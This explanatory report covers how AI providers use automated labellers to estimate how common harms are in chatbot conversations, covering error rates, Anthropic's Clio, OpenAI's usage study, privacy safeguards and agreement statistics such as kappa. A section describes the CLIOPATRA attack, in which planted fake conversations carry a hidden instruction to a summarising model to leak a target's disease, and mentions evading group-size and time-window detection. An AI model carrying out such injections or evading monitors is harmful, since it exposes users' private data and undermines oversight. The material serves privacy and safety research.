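# Disagreement among automated classifiers that monitor real-world AI use

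## What a prevalence figure is and how automated labelling produces it

A prevalence figure is the share of a population that belongs to some category. Epidemiologists publish such figures for diseases, and companies that run AI chatbots now publish them for their users' conversations. For example, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly ChatGPT users who show possible signs of psychosis or mania at about 0.07%, and the share whose conversations include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent at about 0.15%. ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in July 2025 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, *How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025), so these percentages correspond to roughly half a million and one million people.

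Nobody can read enough conversations to count such people by hand, so providers rely on automated labellers. A labeller is anything that assigns a category to a conversation, and a flag is a positive label, which marks the conversation as belonging to the category the provider is looking for. OpenAI cautioned that for events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the reported numbers significantly, and it gave no error rates for the labeller that produced them.

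### From a private log to a percentage

In an invented conversation, a tenant tells a chatbot about an eviction notice, mentions three nights without sleep, adds "I don't see the point of carrying on", and asks for help with a letter to the landlord. The chatbot drafts the letter, the tenant asks for a more formal version, and the conversation ends there. The chatbot's provider wants to know what share of messages shows signs of suicidal thoughts.

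The provider stores the conversation in a log and draws a sample from that log. To measure how much ChatGPT use is for paid work, Chatterji and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and two universities, sampled about 1.1 million conversations and picked one message from each. They left out users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, people who were not logged in, deleted conversations, and accounts that OpenAI had banned or deactivated. If the tenant had deleted the conversation the next morning, it could not have entered the sample. Such exclusions may matter little in a study of office work, but a study of misuse that leaves out banned accounts misses some of the users it is meant to count.

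Suppose the sampled message is the tenant's last one, the request for a more formal letter. Read alone, it shows no sign of suicidal thoughts. Chatterji and colleagues addressed this problem by also giving the labeller the ten preceding messages, after a separate tool had removed personal details. Their labeller was a language model, GPT-5 mini, whose instructions contained a written definition and an example of each answer. It had to answer 1 or 0 to whether the user's last message seemed likely to be related to work or employment. For the tenant, the question would be about suicidal thoughts, and the definition would have to specify whether a request for a formal letter counts because of a remark two messages earlier.

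The analysts don't see the letter or the remark. They see only the labels, each a 1 or a 0, and count them. If 500 of a million sampled messages are labelled 1, the provider can publish a figure of 0.05%. It can also multiply a percentage by total traffic to estimate the number of messages. Chatterji and colleagues knew the exact total of daily consumer messages in June 2025, which was 2,627 million. Their labeller classified 27% of the sample as work, which gave them an estimate of 716 million work messages a day. That estimate depends on how the labeller classified each sampled message, while the total was measured directly from traffic.

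The 0.05% is the measured prevalence, the share that the labeller flags. The true prevalence is the share that actually belongs to the category. The two are equal only if the labeller makes no errors or its errors happen to cancel out. For many categories, the true share cannot be known even in principle, because the category depends on what a user meant. Chatterji and colleagues write of their own categories that "we never directly observe the ground truth".

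### Word lists, classifiers, prompted models and people

The simplest labeller is a word list, which flags any message containing one of a set of words or patterns. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026), in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, built a list for insults, threats and pressure that users aim at a chatbot, with 7 to 16 patterns in each of eight categories. Anyone can inspect such a list, and it always gives the same answer for the same message. How often its flags are correct depends heavily on the category. Zeng and colleagues had a language model check samples of the flags, and it confirmed 82% of those for jailbreaks and 12% of those for profanity. Jailbreaks are attempts to talk a model out of its rules, and they often use stock phrases, while people also swear in fiction and in text they quote. A list for suicide would probably miss the tenant's remark,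 which contains no word likely to be on it.

A trained classifier learns from labelled examples. It usually returns a score, which the operator turns into a flag by choosing a threshold. The classifier can pick up phrasings that no list contains, but it also learns any mistakes in the examples. Microsoft's *Technical approach for classifying human-AI interactions at scale* describes saving money by having a language model label a set of conversations and then training a small neural network to reproduce those labels. The small network is therefore trained to treat the language model's errors as correct labels.

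With a prompted language model, the operator writes the category's definition in ordinary prose and the model applies it, so the operator can change the category by editing the text. Microsoft runs such labellers on hundreds of millions of sampled Bing Chat conversations a week. A prompted model can take the sleepless nights and the eviction into account, and might well flag the tenant. Its labels can also change for reasons unrelated to the conversation. When Microsoft's engineers put ten conversations into one prompt to save money, an average of 15–20% of the subject labels changed between repeated runs of the same prompt. New model versions caused subtler shifts. The distinction between trained and prompted labellers is not sharp. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) are versions of the company's chatbot Claude, some only prompted and others fine-tuned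 (trained further for the task).

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, and having them read private conversations raises privacy objections. They mainly supply reference labels, which researchers treat as correct when they check another labeller. The conversations with these labels form the validation sample. Because private logs are off limits, researchers often take this sample from public data, as Chatterji and colleagues did with WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with OpenAI's models. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI gathered it by offering free access to people who accepted a notice, quoted in *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), that their data "may be published or shared". WildChat's users are not representative of the public. The Allen Institute for AI warns that the service attracted mainly developers and people in the IT sector, and that its anonymity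 may have encouraged toxic use. A labeller may therefore make more errors, or different ones, on a provider's own traffic than on WildChat.

### Four rates from one table

A researcher who has reference labels can sort every conversation in the validation sample into one of four cells. In the invented example below, 100 of 1,000 conversations truly belong to the category.

| | True case | Not a case | Total |
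|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

- **Sensitivity**, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the labeller flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- **The false positive rate** is the share of non-cases that it flags: 45 of 900, or 5%.
- **Specificity** is one minus the false positive rate: 95%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged conversations that are true cases: 80 of 125, or 64%.

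True prevalence in this sample is 10%, and measured prevalence is 12.5%. Readers easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. Here the labeller wrongly flags 5% of the harmless conversations, but 36% of its flags are wrong because harmless conversations outnumber true cases nine to one. This gap widens as the category gets rarer.

### Labelling to measure and labelling to enforce

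Providers label conversations both to learn how common something is and to act on what they find. At Anthropic, classifiers that run during a conversation can lead to extra instructions for the model, a blocked response, a warning or an account closure. The company describes monitoring the prevalence of particular harms as a separate activity.

A count can be right even when many of the labels are wrong. Suppose the labeller in the table had wrongly flagged 20 harmless conversations instead of 45. With its 80 correct flags, it would have flagged 100 conversations, which is the number of true cases. The published figure of 10% would be correct because the 20 wrong flags would offset the 20 missed cases. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020), a machine-learning paper about estimating the size of categories, uses a similar example to show that accurate counting does not require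 accurate classification. The count becomes unreliable when one kind of error outnumbers the other by an unknown amount.

This cancelling does not help enforcement. If a flag closes an account, 20 people wrongly lose their accounts, and the 20 missed cases do nothing to offset that. The acceptable number of false positives depends on the consequence of a flag. Showing the tenant a crisis-line number they did not need does little harm, and a provider may accept many such errors to miss fewer people in danger. A wrongful ban does much more harm. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for the first half of 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals. About one appeal in ten succeeded. That share is not an error rate for Anthropic's classifiers, since the company also bans accounts for other reasons, such as use from unsupported regions, and most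 banned users never appealed.

Some providers have a person review flags before imposing a penalty. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system at Anthropic that groups conversations by topic so that staff can look for patterns of use. The system has helped Anthropic find networks of abusive accounts, but the company takes no automated enforcement action based on these groupings alone.

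### Who disagrees with whom

Two labellers can apply the same definition and return different labels. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) tested this with four language models that used the same rubric to grade how chatbots handled suicide risk in conversations. Reliability across the four was 0.78, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. When a single model graded the same material five times, its reliability with itself was between 0.92 and 0.98. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences between the models rather than chance variation within each.

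A single labeller can also label the same conversation differently under two definitions. The medical information service epocrates reports on a study in which a language model scored conversations from an enlarged version of WildChat for mental health content. A conservative definition required the user to ask explicitly for help, while an expansive one also included conversations that touched on mental health without asking for guidance. The tenant, who asks for help with a letter and not with despair, might count only under the expansive definition, and neither label would be a mistake.

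Prevalence figures often differ in both the labeller and the definition. Zeng and colleagues ran their word list and OpenAI's moderation classifier over the same 1.5 million user messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection from a site where people compare chatbots. The word list flagged 31,755 messages and the classifier's harassment and hate categories flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 messages appeared in both sets. The word list is meant to detect hostility towards the assistant, while the classifier is meant to detect toxic content, including content that a user politely requests. Either result could be mistaken for "the rate of user hostility", although the two mostly cover different messages.

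Validation studies usually report how much a labeller disagrees with humans. In the study that epocrates describes, the model reached 87% sensitivity and 95% specificity against 370 human-coded conversations, with a precision of 67%. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, reports weaker results for one category. Its labeller sorted conversations into Asking, Doing and Expressing, where Expressing means that the user wants neither information nor a task done. Against one author's labels for 194 conversations, recall for Expressing was 0.78 and precision was 0.35. At those rates, the labeller assigns the category about 2.2 times as often as the human did (0.78 divided by 0.35), and the study treats its figure for Expressing as a noisy upper bound.

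Humans also disagree with each other. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a model's response to a distressed user was desirable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies without discussing hard cases. On average, two of them gave the same label to 99% of the texts when judging whether a text contained negative campaigning, but to 53% when judging whether the rhetoric was emotive, which is about what coin tosses would produce for a yes-or-no label.

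### What a disagreement proves

Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a human disagree, the model may be wrong, the human may be wrong, or the text and the rule may allow more than one defensible reading. The third explanation seems to account for much of the disagreement in their data. The 13 language models they tested disagreed with each other far more on the texts that had also divided the three humans. When they rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on a statistic related to kappa, the usual measure of agreement beyond chance. The texts had not changed, so much of the earlier disagreement must have come from the wording of the rule.

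If the definition is clear enough to give every conversation one right label, exactly one labeller is wrong whenever two give opposite yes-or-no labels. If they disagree on 10% of conversations, their error rates must add up to at least 10%, so at least one of them mislabels 5% or more. This calculation requires no reference labels.

Agreement between two labellers does not show that they are right, because both can make the same mistake. Zeng and colleagues checked a sample of the messages that both the word list and the classifier had flagged, and only 35% contained hostility towards the assistant. Most of the others were erotica and roleplay full of swearing, which both labellers had mistaken for hostility. Of 29 messages that neither had flagged, four did contain such hostility, a small sample but enough to show that both labellers can miss the same case. The same limit applied when Tamkin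 and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a language model that scored conversations for concern from 1 to 5. Where the two disagreed, the researchers found harmless material that the classifiers had flagged, such as requests for help with a résumé and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons, as well as sexually explicit translations that the classifiers had missed. But the comparison treated the language model's scores as the truth, and it could not reveal anything that both had got wrong.

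A provider could get every labeller to agree about the tenant by ruling that unclear remarks count as 0, but the labellers would then all return 0 even if the tenant was planning suicide. Nakamura and colleagues warn that forcing ambiguous texts into a category in this way may raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

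## Classifying conversations without people reading them

A provider that has decided how to label conversations must still apply its rule to conversations it does not want its researchers to read. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a detailed account of how they do this. In Anthropic's system, Clio, a model groups similar conversations, and researchers see only descriptions of the groups. OpenAI chose its categories in advance for its study of how people use ChatGPT and showed researchers only the labels.

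### From conversations to groups in Clio

Clio takes a random sample of conversations and gives each one to a small, cheap model with a question about one attribute, such as the user's overall request. Tamkin and colleagues call these attributes facets. The model answers in at most two sentences and is instructed to leave out names, locations and all other proper nouns. Some facets are instead numbers or fixed categories, such as the language or a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning the conversation is, and Clio only has to count these. For the tenant, the request facet might read "The user asked for a formal letter to a landlord about an eviction". This summary could omit the remark about not carrying on, because it is not a request, and the later steps work from the summary, not the conversation.

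A second model converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the summaries into k groups. It places k centre points among the embeddings, assigns each summary to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until the groups stop changing. Anthropic may use thousands of groups. It keeps the exact values of k secret because abusers could use them to work out how much coordinated activity they could carry out without it showing up as a separate group.

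A larger model reads 50 summaries from inside each group and 50 similar ones from outside it. It uses these to write a two-sentence description of the group and a name of at most ten words, such as "Assist with high school math homework". Clio then arranges the groups into a hierarchy, so an analyst can start from a few dozen broad subjects and work down to thousands of narrow ones. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024.

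Clio applies two filters before an analyst sees anything. First, it drops every group with too few conversations or too few accounts. It counts accounts as well because one person can hold hundreds of conversations about the same subject. A prompted model, the privacy auditor, then grades each description from 1 (could identify an individual) to 5 (contains nothing identifying). Clio removes descriptions that score below 3, the grade for details that might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people.

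The share of sampled conversations in a group can be used to estimate how common a behaviour is, but it depends on where the algorithm drew the boundaries between groups. Tamkin and colleagues note that several groups may describe the same behaviour. A harm could therefore be split among groups that each look minor, or that are each left out because they fall below the minimum size.

These protections apply to research. When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, they switch off the minimum sizes and the audit, and a small number of authorised employees can trace the results to individual accounts.

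### What the accuracy tests measured

Tamkin and colleagues had people compare 200 real conversations with Clio's summaries of them. Half were random conversations from Anthropic's consumer service, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half. The reviewers judged 93% of the random summaries and 98% of the flagged ones accurate. With only 100 random conversations, the true accuracy for that half could plausibly be between 86% and 97%. Most errors occurred in long conversations about several topics, where the summary left out some of the requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The reviewers also checked 5,904 assignments of conversations to groups and found that, on average, 3% of the conversations in a group did not clearly belong there.

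A larger test used invented conversations, for which the researchers knew the right answer. They chose 20 ordinary topics and had Claude generate 19,476 conversations about them in 15 languages. Clio placed 94% of these conversations under their original topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English. On a second set, covering 18 harmful topics such as drug manufacture and academic cheating, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such topics, which also lowered the quality of the invented conversations, and partly to overlap between the topics. The published breakdown by language covers only the ordinary topics.

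The test could not measure how often Clio would mistake ordinary conversations for harmful ones (its false positive rate for harm) or the reverse, because it sorted harmful conversations only among harmful topics and ordinary conversations only among ordinary topics. In a real log with one harmful conversation per thousand, these mistakes would matter most. The test was probably also easier than real traffic, because Claude wrote the conversations it then summarised, whereas real users make typing errors, change the subject and leave things unsaid.

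### Attempts to extract private details

To measure privacy, Tamkin and colleagues ran the auditor on data from 5,000 real conversations at successive stages. It found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the group descriptions. The auditor had correctly judged 98% of 1,237 test examples. But this evaluation relied on one model to check the work of others, and nobody tried to make the system leak private information.

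Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested what a determined attacker could do. They built their own copy of Clio from the published prompts and ran it on 1,000 WildChat conversations, to which they added invented medical conversations as targets, one per run. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wanted to learn the disease. The attack worked as follows:

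1. The attacker writes a fake conversation around the known details, so that Clio will probably put it in the same group as the target's.
2. The fake conversation contains a hidden instruction that tells the summarising model to reveal the target's disease.
3. If the minimum group size is 50, the attacker submits 49 copies. The group then survives only if the target's conversation joins it.
4. The attacker searches the published descriptions for the known details and reads off the disease.

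With Claude models running the copy of Clio, the best version of the attack found the right disease for 39 of 100 targets, compared with 22 when guessing from the known details alone. Even with the instruction to remove personal information, 49% of the first-stage summaries included the disease. The instruction did not necessarily fail, since a disease does not identify anyone without the person's name, but including it gave the attacker something to extract.

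The attack weakened as the number of conversations grew. Annamalai and colleagues also tested a more cautious attacker, which was given five symptoms and named a disease only when it found one in a matching description. This attacker named a disease for 26% of targets among 1,000 conversations, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000, where every disease it named was correct.

Anthropic has since let outside researchers use Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a pilot in which teams from Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each used it to study about 250,000 conversations. Privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify a user from the output and could not. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project, because the group's description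 kept some of the project's distinctive wording. In its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), Anthropic argues that planting fake conversations is possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile, since outsiders learn a study's sampling window only afterwards and the fakes would have to be picked in a random sample. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance, and that the audit did not consider such an attacker.

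Some arithmetic supports Anthropic's doubts that the attack is practical. If a study samples one conversation in 1,000, an attacker must plant about 49,000 fake conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation still has only a one in 1,000 chance of being included. The attack is therefore a poor way to learn about a particular person. But nothing in Clio's design makes it impossible, and Annamalai and colleagues argue that only a formal guarantee would.

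*Urania* (2025) presents a similar system with differential privacy, which guarantees a mathematical limit on how much any single conversation can change the published output. The system describes groups using only keywords that several conversations share. The limit holds regardless of what an attacker plants, but it also keeps a harm found in only a handful of conversations from having much effect on the output. Tamkin and colleagues had judged such guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces free text.

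Simpler safeguards also hide rare subjects. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted invented email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations. When the group descriptions quoted example conversations, which Clio's descriptions are not meant to do, planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 groups that contained any. The leaks stopped when Mehta required at least 25 conversations per group and deleted text that matched certain patterns, as expected, since the patterns included the format of the planted strings. The number of published groups also fell from 54 to 32, though the missing groups had held only about 7% of the planted strings, and so probably a similar share of the conversations. A minimum size therefore leaves most traffic visible but removes many small subjects, and a severe harm is likely to be a small subject. Anthropic plans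 to raise its own minimums substantially in future studies.

### Five classifiers and a clean room

Chatterji and colleagues did not need to police free-text descriptions, because no free text left their system. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, an internal OpenAI tool called Privacy Filter, itself based on a language model, removed personal details from the roughly 1.1 million sampled messages and the ten messages before each. The system also cut every message to 5,000 characters, because long inputs can make labels less consistent. Five prompted classifiers then labelled the result:

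- whether the message was likely to be part of paid work;
- whether the user was Asking, Doing or Expressing;
- which of 24 topics it concerned, such as translation or computer programming;
- which of 332 work activities from a US government list it matched, with "ambiguous" as a further option;
- whether the user seemed satisfied with the answer, for which the classifier also saw the next two messages.

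The researchers received only the labels, and their software did not display the messages. A label from a short fixed list can reveal much less than a sentence written by a model, so the hidden instruction in *CLIOPATRA* would have had no description to corrupt. But a fixed list cannot identify kinds of use that nobody thought to put on it, which Anthropic built Clio to find.

Each preparatory step can remove evidence that a harm labeller would need. The tenant's remark came two messages before the request for a formal letter, so the ten messages of context would include it, but they would miss a plan that a user mentioned thirty messages earlier. The limit of five thousand characters is roughly 800 words of English, and if the end of a message is cut, any request that the user typed after pasting in a long document is lost. Deleting names could make a threat against a real person look like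 fiction. These losses matter little for deciding whether a message concerns office work, but they would all affect a study of harm that copied the design.

The researchers also wanted to know how people in different occupations use ChatGPT. A vendor assembled employment and education data from public sources for about 130,000 users and held them in a data clean room, a secure environment where analysts can run approved calculations on records they cannot see. A committee of six co-authors, and then the outside partner, had to approve each query. The clean room returned only results that covered at least 100 users. If the data included only 99 anaesthesiologists, they would appear under a broader heading such as medical professionals, or not at all.

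This threshold would hide some of the harms that providers most want to measure. OpenAI reports possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of weekly users. At that rate, a sample of 130,000 users would include about 91 such people, and the clean room would suppress the category. A category with no figure in such a study may therefore still contain users.

### Who is missing from the ChatGPT sample

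Some of the exclusions in the ChatGPT study would raise an estimate of harm, and others would lower it. The effects in this table are inferences, since the study did not measure harm.

| Left out | Probable effect on an estimate of harm |
|---|---|
| Users who opted out of model training | Uncertain, but too low if people with something to hide opt out more often |
| Users who gave their age as under 18 | Misses harm to minors, except those who gave a false age or none |
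| Banned or deactivated accounts | Too low for misuse, which is a common reason for a ban |
| Deleted conversations | Too low if people delete what embarrasses or incriminates them |
| People who were not logged in | Uncertain |
| Business, Enterprise and Education plans | Too high as a figure for all ChatGPT use, if work accounts contain less personal distress |

The size of the error depends on how many conversations are missing and how different they are. If a share *e* of all conversations is missing, the true prevalence is

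P = (1 − e) × P(included) + e × P(missing).

Suppose that 5% of conversations are missing, and that a kind of misuse occurs in 0.1% of the included conversations and 2% of the missing ones. The true prevalence is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2%, or 0.195%, almost twice what a perfect labeller would find in the sample. A better labeller cannot correct this, because it never receives the missing conversations. The same gap would have little effect on the estimate for work messages, which are common among all kinds of users. If work messages made up 27% of the included data and half that share of the missing 5%, the true share would be 26.3%.

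When Chatterji and colleagues scaled their sample up to all consumer traffic, including people who had opted out of training, they assumed that the missing users behave like those in the sample. A provider that estimated fraud or child exploitation this way, from a sample without banned accounts, would be assuming that the accounts it had banned were no worse than those it had kept.

### Checking a labeller on other people's conversations

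When Chatterji and colleagues checked their classifiers on WildChat, the model's guesses correlated highly with people's. Whether the classifiers work equally well on ChatGPT's own traffic depends on how similar that traffic is to WildChat.

Results from Clio suggest that public collections differ from private traffic. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it on WildChat, they found a large share of requests to write prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, they found many attempts to test the models' limits, including a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Both patterns were less prominent on Claude's consumer service, where coding and business tasks dominated.

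Such differences change a labeller's error rates even if the labeller stays the same. Suppose a classifier for suicidal thoughts detects 90% of explicit statements and 40% of veiled ones like the tenant's. If 80% of the true cases in the public collection are explicit, its sensitivity there is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. If 30% of the true cases in the provider's own log are explicit, its sensitivity falls to 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 40%, or 55%. A provider that relied on the public collection would believe it was missing 20% of true cases when it was missing 45%.

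Anthropic's pilot ran into this problem. The outside researchers wrote the questions that Claude answered about each conversation and tested the wording on WildChat, where they could check the answers against the conversations. Some questions that had worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, and Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its own teams normally revise a question over several weeks, but the outside groups could not, because each new set of results would have required another privacy review. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had distorted them.

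The errors can be biased towards finding harm. A model asked what went wrong in a conversation will report a problem even when there was none, unless it has the option to answer that nothing did. Anthropic therefore warns against drawing conclusions about harm from questions without that option. It also warns that group descriptions tend to reflect the worst interpretation of the conversations, partly because Clio's prompts ask the model to describe harmful behaviour clearly and to slightly prefer such descriptions. An analyst who sees only the descriptions cannot tell whether the conversations are as harmful as they sound.

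### Consent, restricted review and customer-held data

A provider could read real conversations without breaking a promise by asking some of its users for permission, as WildChat's users agreed to publication. The conversations would come from the provider's own service, which would fix the mismatch between products but not the mismatch between people. Someone who uses a chatbot to plan a fraud is unlikely to volunteer, and someone in distress may not want a stranger to read about it. What users consent to also matters. The Claude Code conversations in Anthropic's pilot came from consumers who had agreed to let the company use their data to improve its models, but the outside researchers still received only grouped results.

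Restricted human review avoids the problem of volunteers. Anthropic allows a small number of employees to read conversations for limited purposes, including enforcement and audits of its safety systems. Rules like these allowed reviewers to check the 200 conversations in the Clio study. But to find enough cases in a rare category, reviewers would need to read a very large number of conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 belongs to a category, a random sample of 100 will contain no cases about 90% of the time, and finding 100 cases would require reading around 100,000 conversations. Reading only flagged conversations is far quicker and shows how many flags are correct, but it leaves out the cases that the labeller missed.

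Some business customers require zero data retention, which means the provider keeps none of their conversations. Automated tools can still screen each request as it arrives, but an attacker can split a task into many requests that each look harmless. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, this was why the company began keeping data for 30 days with its Fable 5 model, a policy that many customers in regulated industries found hard to accept.

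Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic released as a public beta in November 2026, instead keeps conversations in the customer's own cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for stolen login details and signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyber or biological weapons. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that a detection produces a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security staff can then look up the conversations and decide whether the flag was right. Employees of Anthropic and the cloud companies cannot read the conversations, and Anthropic does not use them to train its classifiers. Anthropic has not disclosed the window's length (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your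 Claude logs stay in your cloud*), so outsiders cannot judge how far apart an attacker would have to space the steps of an attack to avoid detection.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI sees only the category and severity of an alert. A customer who wants to appeal can choose to share the conversation.

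These systems send flags to people who may read the real text and who know the business it came from. A bank's security team can tell an authorised test of its network from an attack much better than a reviewer working from WildChat could. The team can therefore measure the precision of the flags it receives, but it won't learn about missed cases unless it also reads conversations without flags. The provider may learn even less. Customers who share conversations on appeal mostly believe a flag was wrong, so those conversations would make the labeller look worse than it is.

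A customer could help close this gap without disclosing any text. Its staff could label a random sample of stored conversations and send the provider four counts, which are enough to calculate sensitivity and the false positive rate: correct flags, wrong flags, missed cases and correctly ignored conversations. Neither company's announcement includes such an exchange. Counts from different customers could be combined only if their reviewers applied the same definition. Counts from banks and software firms would also reveal little about how well a labeller handles a tenant's despair on a consumer service.

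## Measuring agreement between labellers

A provider without trusted reference labels can still have two labellers classify the same conversations and count how often they agree. Krippendorff, in *Intercoder agreement with ATLAS.ti*, ranks this above checking whether one labeller repeats its own answers, but below comparing answers with trusted reference labels. Researchers rely on agreement between labellers because such reference labels rarely exist.

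### Four measures of agreement

Raw agreement is the share of conversations to which two labellers give the same label. It is easy to understand but can be misleadingly high for a rare category. If 3% of conversations belong to a category, a labeller that never flags anything agrees with a perfect labeller 97% of the time. In the appendix to a 2025 study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic describes testing its labelling prompts on WildChat and revising them until people and Claude agreed more than 80% of the time. Whether 80% was a demanding threshold depends on how many of the test conversations belonged to each category.

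Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the raw agreement. Pe is the agreement expected if each labeller flagged conversations at random, at the same rate as before. If one labeller flags a share f₁ of conversations and the other a share f₂, then Pe = f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂). Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement, and negative for agreement below chance. Kappa suits two labellers choosing between unordered categories.

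Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to three or more labellers, usually human reviewers. Each conversation's score is the share of pairs of its labels that agree. If two of three reviewers flag a conversation and the third does not, one of the three pairs agrees, so the score is one third. Po, the observed agreement, is the average of these scores. Pe, the agreement expected by chance, is calculated from all the reviewers' labels pooled together. If 10% of those labels are flags, Pe is 0.1² + 0.9², or 0.82. Every conversation needs the same number of labels, but different people can label different conversations.

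Krippendorff's alpha also works when some labels are missing or when the labels are ordered, as with Clio's ratings of concern from 1 to 5. It compares the observed disagreement, Do, with the disagreement expected by chance, De:

α = 1 − Do / De

The analyst chooses how much each disagreement counts. With squared distances, a disagreement between ratings of 1 and 5 counts sixteen times as much as one between ratings of 4 and 5. A weighted version of Cohen's kappa applies such weights to disagreements between two labellers.

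### Why kappa falls when a category is rare

In the invented example below, two labellers classify 1,000 conversations twice, once for a rare category and once for a category that covers about half of them. They disagree on 20 conversations each time.

| | Rare category | Balanced category |
|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 10 | 490 |
| Only the first flags | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second flags | 10 | 10 |
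| Neither flags | 970 | 490 |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 96.08% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on positives | 50% | 98% |
| Agreement on negatives | 99% | 98% |

For the rare category, each labeller flags 2% of conversations, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.02² + 0.98², or 96.08%. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608), or 0.49. Agreement on positives is the share of the labellers' combined flags that the other labeller matched. Here 20 of the 40 flags matched, so agreement on positives is 50%.

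Kappa and agreement on positives are almost equal in the first column. When both labellers flag the same share f of conversations, kappa equals (A − f) / (1 − f), where A is the agreement on positives. For a rare category, f is close to zero, so kappa is close to A.

Whether kappa misleads in such cases has been in dispute for decades. Feinstein and Cicchetti described the combination of high raw agreement and low kappa as a paradox in 1990, as Shankar and Bangdiwala recount in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (2014). Critics object that kappa can change when the labellers have not. Suppose that two labellers each have a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%, and that they make their mistakes independently. Their agreement then depends on the conversations they receive:

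| True prevalence | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 79% | 0.58 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.46 |
| 1% | 90% | 0.10 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.01 |

Raw agreement rises down the table while kappa falls sharply. The low kappa reflects a real problem, because at a prevalence of 0.1%, more than 98% of each labeller's flags are false, and the two labellers mostly flag different harmless conversations. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* emphasises that kappa depends strongly on prevalence, but concludes that in some circumstances it can indicate how far labelling errors distort an estimated association, such as a link between heavy use and distress. Since kappa describes two labellers on a particular mix of conversations, a kappa from a sample with many harmful conversations will usually be too high for a provider's ordinary traffic.

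Statisticians have proposed replacements for kappa that fall less when a category is rare. Gwet's AC1 estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.98 for the rare category above. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* finds AC1 largely unaffected by prevalence, and Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend the B-statistic, which also gives 0.98. But both measures can be high even when raters never agree on a rare case. In one of Shankar and Bangdiwala's test tables, two raters agree on 90 of 100 cases, all in the common category. AC1 is 0.89 and the B-statistic is 0.895, while kappa is −0.05. If the rare category were suicidal planning, AC1 and the B-statistic would indicate good agreement between two labellers that had never found the same case.

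Results are also hard to compare when they use different measures. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) cites a comparison in which 20 measures gave significantly different results on the same data. Many researchers describe kappa values in words, calling 0.21–0.40 "fair", 0.41–0.60 "moderate" and 0.61–0.80 "substantial". These cut-offs are based on their inventors' opinion, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying them to AC1.

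Another weakness of kappa, for anyone estimating prevalence, is that it can be higher when two labellers disagree more about how common a harm is. In the table, both labellers reported a prevalence of 2%, and kappa was 0.49. Suppose instead that the first labeller flags 20 conversations in 1,000, and the second flags the same 20 and another 20. Raw agreement is still 98% and kappa rises to 0.66, but the second labeller's measured prevalence is now twice the first's.

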